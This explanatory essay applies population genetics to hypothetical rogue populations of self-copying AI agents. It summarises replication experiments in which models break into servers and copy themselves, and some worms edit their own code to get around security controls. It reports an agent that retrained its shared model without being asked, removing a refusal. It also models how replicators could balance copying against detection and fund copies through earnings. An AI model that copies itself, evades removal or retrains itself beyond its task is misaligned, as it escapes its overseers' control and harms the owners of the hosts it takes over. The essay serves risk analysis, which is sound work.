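# How fast replication-favoring variants take over a population of self-copying AI agents: the population genetics

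## What is being modelled, and which ideas from population genetics does it need?

Population genetics studies how the share of a heritable type in a population changes from one generation to the next. Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane worked out most of its core mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s. They developed it for genes, but it applies to anything that copies itself, provided the copies resemble their parent. Self-copying software fits that description, and in principle AI agents do too.

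An agent is a running AI system that can act on computers, for instance by typing commands. It consists of files that hold a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its prompts, its stored memory and the code that connects the model to the machine. Its host is the computer, device or rented account on which it runs. A rogue population would be a set of agents that run and copy themselves without human control. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining one. If one did arise, some agents might copy themselves or survive better than others and pass that advantage to their copies. Population genetics would then describe how fast they displaced the rest. Population geneticists call such a rise, from rare to nearly universal, a sweep.

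### One agent in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 agents occupy every host they can reach. Deletions and hardware failures remove agents as fast as copying adds them, so an ordinary agent leaves one surviving copy on average before it disappears. One agent's prompt has an extra line telling it to check that each copy has started properly. Because of that line, it leaves 1.05 surviving copies on average, and its copies carry the line too.

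All agents that share the extra line form a variant. The other 999 agents are the resident type, which the variant competes against. A copying generation is the average time from the start of an agent to the start of its copies. Time is measured in these generations rather than in days because advantages are counted per generation. An agent's fitness is the average number of surviving copies it leaves, which is 1 for a resident and 1.05 for the variant. Fitness doesn't measure general ability, so a very capable agent that never copies itself has a fitness of zero. The selection coefficient, s, is the variant's relative advantage per copying generation, here 0.05. This 5% is an assumption, so all calculations that use it are illustrative.

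The figure of 1.05 copies is an average, since each agent leaves a whole number of copies. If copies arrive independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), the variant has a 35% chance (e^−1.05) of leaving none, compared with 37% (e^−1) for a resident. The better copier is therefore almost as likely as a resident to vanish within a generation. Random changes like this in a type's share are called genetic drift, and they arise because finite numbers of agents copy or die by chance.

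### Drift and selection in one model

The Wright–Fisher model, which Fisher and Wright developed around 1930, puts drift and selection together in what amounts to a lottery. Each generation has N places. To fill a place in the next generation, the model draws a parent at random from the present one, and the same parent can come up again. A resident holds one ticket in each draw and a variant agent holds 1 + s tickets. If the variant's present share is p, each new place goes to it with probability

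p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

and its number in the next generation follows a binomial distribution, the one that governs N tosses of a biased coin. Then the draw starts again from the new share. The model assumes that N stays constant, that whole generations replace one another at once and that any agent can take any place. Real agents would break all of these assumptions to some degree, but the model gives a baseline.

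With 1,000 agents and s = 0.05, one generation works out as follows. The random swing is one standard deviation.

| Variant agents now | Average gain from selection | Typical random swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| 900 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 990 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, chance changes the numbers more than selection does in one generation. But random changes go both ways and partly cancel, while selection always acts in the same direction. Around the middle of the range, 25 generations of selection add up to about 25 times the effect of one generation, while 25 generations of drift add up to only about five times the typical change in one. This doesn't help a lone agent much, because most of its risk of being lost falls in the first few generations.

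The strength of drift depends on how many agents become parents, so the total number of agents can be misleading. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 agents, chosen at random, are on hosts from which they can reach new ones, and those 50 produce the entire next generation. The share of a variant that makes up half the population would then typically change by about 7 percentage points per generation instead of 1.6. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of the idealized population that would show as much drift as the real one. Here it is about 50, although 1,000 agents are running.

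### The replicator equation

Once a variant has many carriers in a large population, chance roughly averages out and one equation can stand in for the lottery. Let the variant's numbers grow at rate r_V and the resident's at rate r_R, where a growth rate means copies made minus agents lost, per agent and unit of time. The variant's share p is its number divided by the total. Differentiating that fraction gives

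dp/dt = (r_V − r_R) p(1 − p)

If t counts copying generations, the difference between the growth rates is approximately s when s is small, so

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation, in which each type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its fitness and the population's average fitness. The factor p(1 − p) explains the shape of the table's middle column. A variant gains slowly when it is rare, because few agents carry it, and when it is very common, because few residents remain to displace. The process is easier to follow through the odds, p/(1 − p), which rise by about 5% every generation when s = 0.05, whatever the starting point.

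Only the difference between the two growth rates appears in the equation, so it applies whether the population is growing, steady or shrinking. A variant can gain share even while its numbers fall, if the residents' numbers fall faster.

Both models assume that agents vary, that copies inherit the variation, and that the variation affects how many surviving copies an agent leaves. Selection requires all three conditions, and any of them can fail. Agents that all download the same weights and run the same prompt do not vary. An agent that copies quickly because it happens to run on a fast machine does not pass on that advantage, since its copies run on whatever machines they find. If a variant differs only in the language of its log files, its share will drift without any trend.

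### How far self-copying has got

Early tests measured the components of self-copying separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench in 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their developer's systems, setting them up on new computers and staying there for long periods. The five leading models tested succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries per task, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families. Because RepliBench scored the components separately, it did not show whether any model could complete the whole process.

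Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 agents from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and instructed each one ten times to copy itself onto a device it could already access. A trial succeeded if the model and its agent software were running on the target and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These estimates are imprecise, since seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 89%.

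A worm also has to break into its targets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from Palisade Research, included this step, using target servers that each had one simple flaw and no defences. Leaving out the runs in which a model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 33% of runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Among proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, reached 6%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19% to 7%.

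Palisade's replicas could also copy themselves, which a population requires. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B replicas succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again without refusals. The targets had different security flaws, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that copies degrade. A population can still grow at these low rates if each agent makes enough attempts, because growth depends on copies per lifetime rather than per attempt. At a 6% success rate, an agent must make about 17 attempts to leave one copy on average, the minimum that keeps a population from shrinking.

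In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself from server to server through the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before they stopped it. That is about 54 minutes per copying generation. Generations may be much longer in other settings. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines for 15 unattended runs of seven days each. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 hosts and went through 5.1 generations, with a maximum of 7. Dividing seven days by 5.1 gives a crude estimate of a day and a half per generation, though the true figure may be shorter because spread could have stalled once the easier hosts ran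 out. At the same 5% advantage per generation, a variant would take over more than thirty times faster with hour-long generations than with generations of a day and a half.

Seven generations are also far too few for a sweep. A heritable 5% advantage would have multiplied the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.05^7, or 1.41. In a population of 20 agents, one carrier would have become 1.4 on average, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

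The most recent experiment used cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). In the fifth trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. Zhou and Freeman project that a replicator running on household devices would be slow, with a doubling time of days. Doubling time equals the length of a copying generation if each agent makes one copy and both keep running, but otherwise the two can differ.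 Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past improvement continues.

### What the critics' objections change

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the researchers had left the target machines open to anyone, with no login required. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed", Nolan reported. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. It also notes that Anthropic's post presents the result as an upper bound because of the open port. Air and colleagues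 make a similar concession about their own targets, and add that they told the agent the name of its target. They think the main bottleneck in the wild would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors.

The open targets are a serious problem for estimating a growth rate from these experiments, because real hosts would resist and agents would leave fewer copies. They also hide some of the differences on which selection would act, since a variant that is better at getting in has no advantage when every target is open.

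The agents had been told to spread, which matters more for how a rogue population might begin than for its population genetics. In Palisade's three-hop chain, each agent passed the original prompt to its copy, so the instruction to spread was heritable, like any other part of the agent. The evidence on whether models would start copying themselves unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite tests by the AI Security Institute in which no model tried to do so spontaneously, although the capability it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure.

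Population genetics also assumes that offspring inherit their parent's traits, but in some of these tests the copies ran a different model from the one that made them. According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 directed the copying in Anthropic's network test from a separate server, because the emulated devices were too small to run it, and installed a different model with 8 billion parameters on them. Claude and GPT likewise copied Qwen's weights in the Palisade tests, because they had no access to their own. The replicas that Opus 4.6 set up would therefore not inherit its 81% success rate. The Fudan systems, Palisade's Qwen agents and the worm of Guan and colleagues come closer to true replicators, because their copies ran the same model as the parent. Some of the worm's agents also rewrote parts of their own code, which is a possible source of variation.

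Zhou and Freeman conclude, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). No one has published a selection coefficient for self-copying AI agents either. These experiments measured whether agents could copy themselves, but did not have two heritable types compete for the same hosts. Comparing success rates between separate runs instead would take many more runs. To reliably distinguish a success rate of 33% from one 5% higher in relative terms (34.7%), a laboratory would need roughly 13,000 runs of each type, while Palisade's whole campaign had just over 1,000.

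## What varies and is inherited when an AI agent copies itself?

Computers can copy files perfectly. An agent that moves a weight file to a new host can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and compare it with the original's. Even one wrong bit among hundreds of billions would show up. This raises an objection to applying population genetics to these agents. Organisms keep producing new differences through mutation, but a population descended from a single weight file does not, so selection could sort out the differences present at the start and would then stop.

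The objection is right about weight files that nobody edits, but most of an agent's other parts change far more often. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, observes that most of an agent's capability lies in its weights, but says it is far from clear which parts make up the agent's "self". We can apply population genetics without settling that question, because any part counts if differences in it pass to an agent's copies and affect how many surviving copies the agent leaves.

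### The layers of inheritance

Nobody has measured how often each part would change in a rogue population. The table gives rough expectations from how such systems work.

| Layer | How often it changes | How faithfully copies receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rarely, because a change takes training or a direct edit | Exactly, unless the agent compresses them or downloads another version |
| Fine-tuned adapter (a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model) | Occasionally, if the agent has data and hardware for training | Exactly, but it works only with a matching model |
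| System prompt (standing instructions) | Rarely by accident, but at any time if the agent can edit it | Exactly as a file, loosely if the parent rewrites it |
| Memory files | Constantly | Often only in part, because agents summarize and discard old entries |
| Notes for later copies | As often as every generation | Exactly as a file, though the contents go out of date |
| Tool code | Mostly when something fails or a new host needs it | Exactly as a file, but not if the copy writes its own |
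| Choice of model | At any time, with one changed setting | Exactly, if the new host can run or reach the same model |

Weights are the largest layer. At two bytes per number, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, which would need 12 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could instead download the weights again from a public hub, so the parent would pass on little more than the model's name. A copy on weaker hardware might have to store the weights at lower precision or run a smaller model, and its own copies could inherit that loss.

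In tests by Palisade Research, a replica received the weights, the prompt and the harness, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. When Claude or GPT installed Qwen, only the prompt and harness came from the parent. Guan and colleagues built a worm whose copies use a model on another compromised machine if their own lacks a suitable graphics processor. These copies inherit code and information from their parent, but the model is part of their environment.

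An agent can pass on what it has learned through notes and memory. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models wrote notes that their later copies could read. Nolan reported that the first generation succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time and later generations reached up to 84%. The weights did not have to change. The 84% is a peak, so the typical gain was probably smaller, and the task covers only one step of replication. Notes also go out of date, which may not happen to a better exploit. In the worm experiment, new replicas received their parent's list of remaining targets, and such a list is out of date as soon as another copy takes one of them.

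Every agent may have tool code without inheriting it. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* describes a coding agent that can regenerate itself from a written specification, so the code is disposable and improvements should go into the specification. If copies rebuild their code this way, all of an agent's descendants inherit improvements to its specification, but not chance improvements made only to its code.

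### When a few text files are the unit that copies

A few text files may be the smallest package that makes a distinct agent. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026, runs agents whose instructions and personality take up about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the framework, and the agent can use a commercial or an open-weight model. It can reproduce by copying its text files to a rented server and starting the framework there, without copying any model weights. An agent that spread this way would be a "personality self-replicator". Its files are about a millionth of the size of the 54-gigabyte model and take a fraction of a second to send.

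One reason to expect such agents to evolve is that their text instructions tolerate change. Most random changes to a program's code break it, but an agent can reword, shorten or merge its instructions and still run. Variants should therefore arise often, and those that are better at spreading, or more inclined to spread, would become more common. However, the agents depend on model providers, which can refuse to serve them, and on hosting companies, which can delete their servers. They also need money for both unless they find free services. An agent can get around a refusal by switching to another model, if that model is good enough. The model also limits what any set of instructions can achieve, so selection on the text alone would eventually run out of improvements.

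### Random mutation and directed change

In the standard theory, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and most that affect fitness reduce it. An agent can instead read an error message, work out a fix, test it and keep it only if it helps. Guan and colleagues had not instructed their worm to improve itself, but several times it changed its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Some of these edits got around local security controls. Such an edit starts a new variant only if later replicas carry the altered code.

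Directed changes can also be large. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edits its own code, and its score on a sample of real software problems rose from 17% to 53%. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026), agents forecast a modification's effect before running a full test, then use the result to improve later forecasts. Their average performance over the generations was up to 46% higher than that of HyperAgents, the method Zhao built on. The forecasting knowledge also helped in a new domain, so agents can pass on skill at finding improvements as well as the improvements.

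Agents can change even their weights this way. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models access to their own weights but blocked all training, so that every new value came from the model's own reasoning. The best edit by the 27-billion-parameter version raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. This gain depended on selection among edits, and the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Smaller versions did much worse, and the one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

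An agent may also retrain its model when nobody has asked it to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security lab Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent and an application that ran on the same open-weight model. The application translated requests into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. The researchers asked the agent to fix the outputs and did not mention training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and installed the result, which future instances of the agent would also run on. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and weights at hand, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. They proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it.

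Irregular also showed that self-modification could remove a refusal the model had learned, and the change reached every agent and service that used the model. In a rogue population with separate weight files on separate hosts, the same edit would reach only the descendants of the agent that made it, unless other agents copied the file.

All these changes are meant to help the agent reach its goal, which need not be replication. Irregular's agent, for example, was repairing an application. An agent that gets better at mathematics may not make any more copies of itself. For a worm instructed to spread, the goal is nearly the same as replication, so a fix for a failed break-in probably raises its fitness. For an agent whose goal is to earn money or finish a coding task, directed change could be as neutral for replication as a random edit, or harmful if the improved agent needs hardware that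 few hosts have.

### A model of agents that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what happens when design replaces random mutation. The starting point is the Price equation, a standard result that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. For any trait z, such as the success rate at setting up a copy,

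change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[z′ − z]

Here f is an agent's fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and z′ is the average value of the trait among the agent's copies. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average difference between copies and their parents, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves, and it is zero if copying is exact. If copying is exact and z is fitness itself, the equation becomes Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so it cannot fall.

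The gain from notes could come entirely from the second term. Success at setup would rise even if every agent left the same number of copies, because later copies start with more information than their parents did. So a rise in setup success in a real population would be poor evidence that a favored variant was spreading.

Harris places every possible program on an infinite tree, where each program branches to the successors it might design, with a probability for each branch. Lineages only move outward, so no program ever recurs, and average fitness can fall indefinitely. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, slightly less fit than itself, so selection has no alternative to favor.

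Which lineages last depends on the lineage exponent, Harris's term for the long-run growth factor per generation of all of a program's descendants taken together. This exponent can rank designs differently from immediate fitness. In a hypothetical example, agents of design X leave 1.10 surviving copies each, but their self-edits do slight damage, so the next four generations leave 1.06, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.94. Agents of design Y leave 1.03 in every generation. After three generations, an original X agent has 1.19 descendants on average and a Y agent has 1.09. After five, Y leads by 1.16 to 1.10, although a one-generation test would have favored X.

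Harris gives two conditions that limit such decline. The weaker one requires every program to have at least some fixed chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η = 0.9 and a highest reachable fitness of 1.05, that minimum is 0.945, so the population can still shrink. The stronger condition, η-locking, requires a chance of at least η that the successor is a locked copy, one whose descendants are all identical to it. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, because locked copies preserve each good design while other lineages produce new ones. Exact copying alone does not satisfy this condition, since an exact copy of a self-editing agent will go on editing itself. Agents with read-only code and no means of training come closer to satisfying it.

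Harris's model fits rogue agents only in part. It defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants, whereas vulnerable hosts and takedowns would determine fitness in a rogue population. The equations work regardless of what determines fitness, but they require each program's fitness to stay fixed, and defenders who learn to recognize a common variant would lower that variant's fitness. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems. Because it tracks population shares rather than counting individual agents, a promising design carried by a single agent cannot die out by chance, as it easily could in the Wright–Fisher model.

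### Supply, size and simultaneous change

Directed change alters the inputs to the standard formulas more than the formulas themselves. One input is the rate at which new advantages arise. If each of N agents has a chance U of acquiring a heritable advantage per copying generation, about NU favored variants arise per generation. With 1,000 agents and an assumed U of 1 in 100,000, one arises every 100 generations on average. If the agents look for improvements and U is assumed to be 1 in 100, about ten arise every generation.

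The speed of takeover also depends on the size of each advantage. Suppose setup were the only obstacle to copying, and a variant with notes succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 45% for residents without them. The variant would leave 1.87 times as many copies, so s would be 0.87 rather than the 0.05 of the earlier examples. That is close to the upper limit, because real agents also have to find hosts, get into them and survive there, and notes about setup may not help with those steps.

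The usual picture of a sweep also starts with one carrier. Agents with the same weights that run into the same obstacle may well hit on the same solution, and then a variant has many founders. If a fraction u of the residents make the change in each generation, the replicator equation gains a term:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p) + u(1 − p)

With s = 0.05 and u = 0.01, the new term is larger than the selection term until the variant reaches a 20% share (u/s). When one agent in a thousand carries the variant, the new term is 200 times as large as the selection term. Chance also matters less. A lone carrier with a 5% advantage has a 35% chance of leaving no copies, but the chance that ten independent carriers all leave none is about 3 in 100,000. If every agent makes the change in the same generation, the whole population changes without selection.

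Shared weights could spread mistakes just as quickly. A thousand agents running the same 9-billion-parameter model might all try the kind of edit that took Fan and colleagues' model to zero. Only agents that had not yet made the edit, or had kept a clean copy of the file, would then go on copying themselves.

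## When does a stronger tendency to copy pay, and by how much?

So far we have assumed s = 0.05. But a selection coefficient comes from how often agents copy themselves and how often they are lost, and both rates can in principle be measured.

Let b be the number of copies an agent tries to start per day, F the share of those attempts that reach a free host, and d the agent's removal rate, which covers deletion by defenders, hardware failure and anything else that ends it. A removal rate of 0.5 a day means that an agent lasts two days on average. The growth rate is then

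r = bF − d

If a variant differs from the resident by Δb in copying and Δd in removal, their growth rates differ by FΔb − Δd. Multiplying by T, the length of a copying generation in days, gives the selection coefficient, as long as the difference is small:

s ≈ T(FΔb − Δd)

A stronger tendency to copy raises b but will often raise d too. The owner of a home connection may notice the hours it takes to upload model weights, and searching for new hosts leaves traces in logs. Copying also takes computing time that the agent could have used to hide or earn money.

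Suppose half of all hosts are free, a copying generation lasts two days, and a variant makes 0.1 more attempts a day than the residents. If the extra attempts don't raise the variant's removal rate, s is 0.10. If they raise it by 0.03 a day, s drops to 0.04. If they raise it by 0.06 a day, s is −0.02, and the variant declines even though it copies more than the residents. These rates are invented, like all the rates for rogue agents below.

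### Free hosts and full ones

F appears in the formula because an attempt is wasted if the host is already taken. It multiplies the benefit of copying but not the disadvantage, so the same variant can become more common while free hosts are plentiful and less common once they are scarce.

Suppose two types of agent compete for hosts, and each host can hold only one agent. Type A tries to copy itself 1.0 times a day and has a removal rate of 0.5, while type B tries 0.7 times a day and has a removal rate of 0.25. Each attempt goes to a random host and fails if that host is occupied. A host becomes free as soon as its agent is removed.

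| Share of hosts free | Growth of A per day | Growth of B per day | B's advantage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 83% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 36% | −0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |

On its own, A would fill half the hosts and then stop growing, because half its copy attempts would fail. B can still grow at 0.10 a day at that point. As B spreads, the share of free hosts falls below the 50% that A needs, so A declines and eventually disappears. B starts to grow faster than A well before A stops growing, when only a sixth of the hosts are occupied.

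If one agent of each type started among a million vulnerable hosts, and both grew at exactly their average rates, A would outnumber B by about three to one after 24 days. B would catch up about two weeks later. Starting with 100 of each would shorten the open phase, and A's lead would peak at just under two to one.

B has no single selection coefficient s, because both its advantage and T change when A stops growing. While A is growing freely, most agents are new and the average parent is one day old when it makes a copy, so s is about −0.05. Once A has stopped growing, the average parent is two days old and s is about +0.20.

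Counting copies per lifetime, as the Wright–Fisher model does, would also mislead here. When every host is free, an A agent makes 2.0 copies over its lifetime (1.0/0.5) and a B agent makes 2.8 (0.7/0.25). A still grows faster at first because its copies come sooner and soon make copies themselves. B's larger total decides the outcome only when free hosts are scarce, because B can maintain its numbers even if only 36% of its copy attempts succeed (1/2.8).

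The example leaves out two things that could matter. If owners repair the security flaw after removing an agent, the host never becomes free again, so the open phase ends sooner and both types may die out. A variant's advantage can also depend on its own share of the population, as with free-riders, but in the example it depends only on how many hosts are free.

### The trade-off between transmission and virulence

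Epidemiologists know this problem from parasites. Until the 1980s the conventional wisdom was that parasites should evolve to become harmless, since a parasite that kills its host also ends its own chance to spread. Roy Anderson and Robert May argued in 1982 that harm might come bundled with something useful to the parasite, such as faster transmission. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, write the parasite's fitness in a simple model as

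R₀ = βS/(μ + ν + γ)

R₀ is the number of new infections per infected host. β is the transmission rate, S the density of hosts still open to infection, μ the ordinary death rate of hosts, ν the extra death rate that the parasite causes (its virulence) and γ the rate at which hosts recover. For an agent, β corresponds to copying and μ + ν + γ to its removal rate. Here μ would be hardware failure, γ routine clean-ups and ν the removals that the agent's own activity provokes. The lifetime totals of 2.0 and 2.8 are the R₀ values of A and B.

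Anderson and May tested their idea on the myxoma virus, which was extremely deadly when it reached rabbits in Australia and Britain in the early 1950s and became less deadly over the next decade. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* recounts that deadlier strains also produced longer infections in the rabbits that survived. Strains of intermediate virulence had the highest fitness.

Whether an intermediate tendency to copy is best depends on how quickly the risk of removal rises with copying. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, explain that parasites evolve maximum virulence if transmission rises in a straight line with virulence, but evolve towards a middle value if the gains level off. Similarly, a slightly stronger tendency to copy is favored in agents if F, the chance that an extra attempt finds a free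 host, is greater than the amount by which the attempt raises the removal rate. If every attempt carries the same small risk of setting off an alarm, each extra attempt per day adds the same amount to the removal rate. More copying is then always favored, even in a full environment, provided that it is favored at all. If bursts of activity instead attract disproportionate attention, the removal rate might be d = 0.1 + 0.4b², where b is the number of attempts a day. The best tendency is then 1.25 attempts a day while hosts are plentiful, but only 0.5 once the population has grown as large as it can. Which case is closer to real detection depends on how defenders monitor their systems, and no experiment with self-copying agents has measured this.

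For agents, detection may be a closer parallel than host death. *Death is overrated* considers detection as a possible driver of virulence in diseases, too. If others notice and isolate an infected person, that person stops transmitting without dying, much as a computer owner can delete an agent and keep the machine.

*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) showed the change of sign directly in a laboratory experiment with phage λ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The ordinary virus mostly lies dormant in the cell's genome and is copied when the cell divides. A mutant more often bursts the cell and releases particles that infect others. A dormant virus protects its cell against infection by a second virus, so the two types compete for cells much as A and B compete for hosts.

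The researchers mixed the types in equal numbers and infected 1% of the cells. The mutant gained on the ordinary virus for about seven hours, then lost ground as the infection spread to nearly all cells at around ten hours. In cultures where every cell was infected from the start, the mutant lost ground immediately. A second experiment began with 1%, 10% or 99% of cells infected. The more cells were infected at the start, the lower the mutant's peak, just as A's lead is smaller after a shorter open phase. The researchers had predicted all three patterns with a model that used separately measured traits of the two viruses. The parallel isn't exact, because the dormant virus multiplies with its host and computers do not divide, but Berngruber and colleagues expect a similar reversal wherever faster transmission has a drawback.

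The evidence for the trade-off is weaker. Cressler and colleagues found demonstrations of it "surprisingly uncommon", and few of the experiments had measured the rates that appear in the theory. Six years later, Visher and colleagues listed support from malaria, HIV and several animal diseases. No such data exist for AI agents, so the trade-off between A and B is an assumption, and some variants may escape it. Visher and colleagues point out that a virus new to humans is usually badly adapted to them and may find mutations that improve transmission without any drawback. Early rogue agents would probably be in a similar position. A variant that stopped wasting attempts on machines too small to run it would make more copies and might also attract less attention.

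### What a copy has to earn

Money limits how fast an agent on rented servers can copy itself, because it has to cover its own costs, whereas a worm that breaks into its hosts uses computing power that someone else pays for. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) groups acquiring resources with self-copying and adapting to new obstacles. The four simple agents built for the study could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks. In 2024 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which agents repeatedly make money, buy computing power, run more copies and evade attempts to shut them down.

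A simple budget connects that loop to the growth rate. If an agent earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run and needs k dollars to start a copy, and if it spends its whole surplus on copying, then

b = (e − c)/k

An agent that earns $12 a day, spends $8 a day on running costs and needs $20 to start a copy can afford 0.2 copies a day, or one every five days. If the removal rate is 0.1 a day and the agents have no trouble finding servers, the population grows at 0.1 a day and doubles in about a week.

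Small differences in earnings have a large effect on growth in this model, because running costs absorb most of the income. A variant that earns 10% more has $5.20 a day left over instead of $4, so it can afford 30% more copies. With a generation of five days, s is about 0.3. A variant that earns 10% less has only $2.80 left over, and its growth rate falls from 0.10 to 0.04 a day.

Crowding can limit the population even if there are always more servers to rent. If thousands of agents run the same scam, victims become harder to find and each agent earns less. In the example, growth stops when earnings fall to $10 a day. A variant with half the removal rate could still maintain its numbers at $9, so survival again matters more as crowding increases.

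A parent must also decide how much money to give each copy. Suppose it can pay for 500 million tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. It could give everything to one copy, or 5 million tokens each to 100 copies. The single copy would have longer to find an income, but one theft or mistake could end the line. If 60% of well-funded copies became self-supporting but only 2% of poorly funded ones did, the first plan would produce 0.6 self-supporting copies on average and the second would produce 2. Making many poorly funded copies can therefore produce more self-supporting ones even if nearly all of them fail, unless the failures draw attention to the rest.

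### Wanting to copy and copying

None of these formulas includes an agent's goals. An agent prompted to earn as much money as possible may copy itself because two agents earn more than one. If it copies and disappears at the same rates as an agent prompted to run on as many machines as possible, s is zero, and only drift changes the two variants' shares of the population. A variant's spread would therefore be poor evidence that its agents valued copying, and a population without that goal could grow just as fast.

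The two agents would behave differently once copying no longer served the money-maker's goal. If a new copy cost $11 a day and earned $10, the money-maker would stop copying, while the agent that values copying would continue until its savings ran out. An agent told to earn $10,000 might stop everything once it had the money. In these cases the agent that values copying makes more copies, but that helps it only if enough of them survive. Copies that earn less than they cost soon disappear unless prices recover first.

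The money-maker's restraint could even be an advantage. It might avoid making copies that would compete for the same victims or expose its accounts. It would then behave more like B than A, and in a full environment it could displace an agent that copied at every opportunity. An agent whose goal was to have as many descendants as possible in the long run, and that could work out how, would also slow down as hosts filled up. Such slowing can happen even without foresight. According to Berngruber and colleagues, phage λ becomes more likely to lie dormant when many viruses enter the same cell, which is usually a sign that uninfected cells are scarce.

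An agent's motive for copying itself could also affect how reliably its copies inherit the behavior. Copies inherit an explicit instruction to copy along with the prompt. If copying is only a means to another goal, each new agent has to conclude that copying is worthwhile, and an agent in different circumstances or running on a different model may not.

### Does competition make AI systems selfish?

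*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favor selfish AIs. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, "with or without intent". It doesn't require self-preservation, since an agent can spread its information by sacrificing itself for its copies.

Hendrycks's argument is mainly about AI that companies and armed forces develop and use. These systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, and organizations under competitive pressure adopt whatever gets results and check it less and less. A system that breaks the law when it is unlikely to be caught has more options than one that always obeys the law, and will sometimes do better. Less altruistic systems will outcompete any altruistic ones that developers build.

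Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the conditions for natural selection but deny that it will therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Competition need not make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand it. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs.

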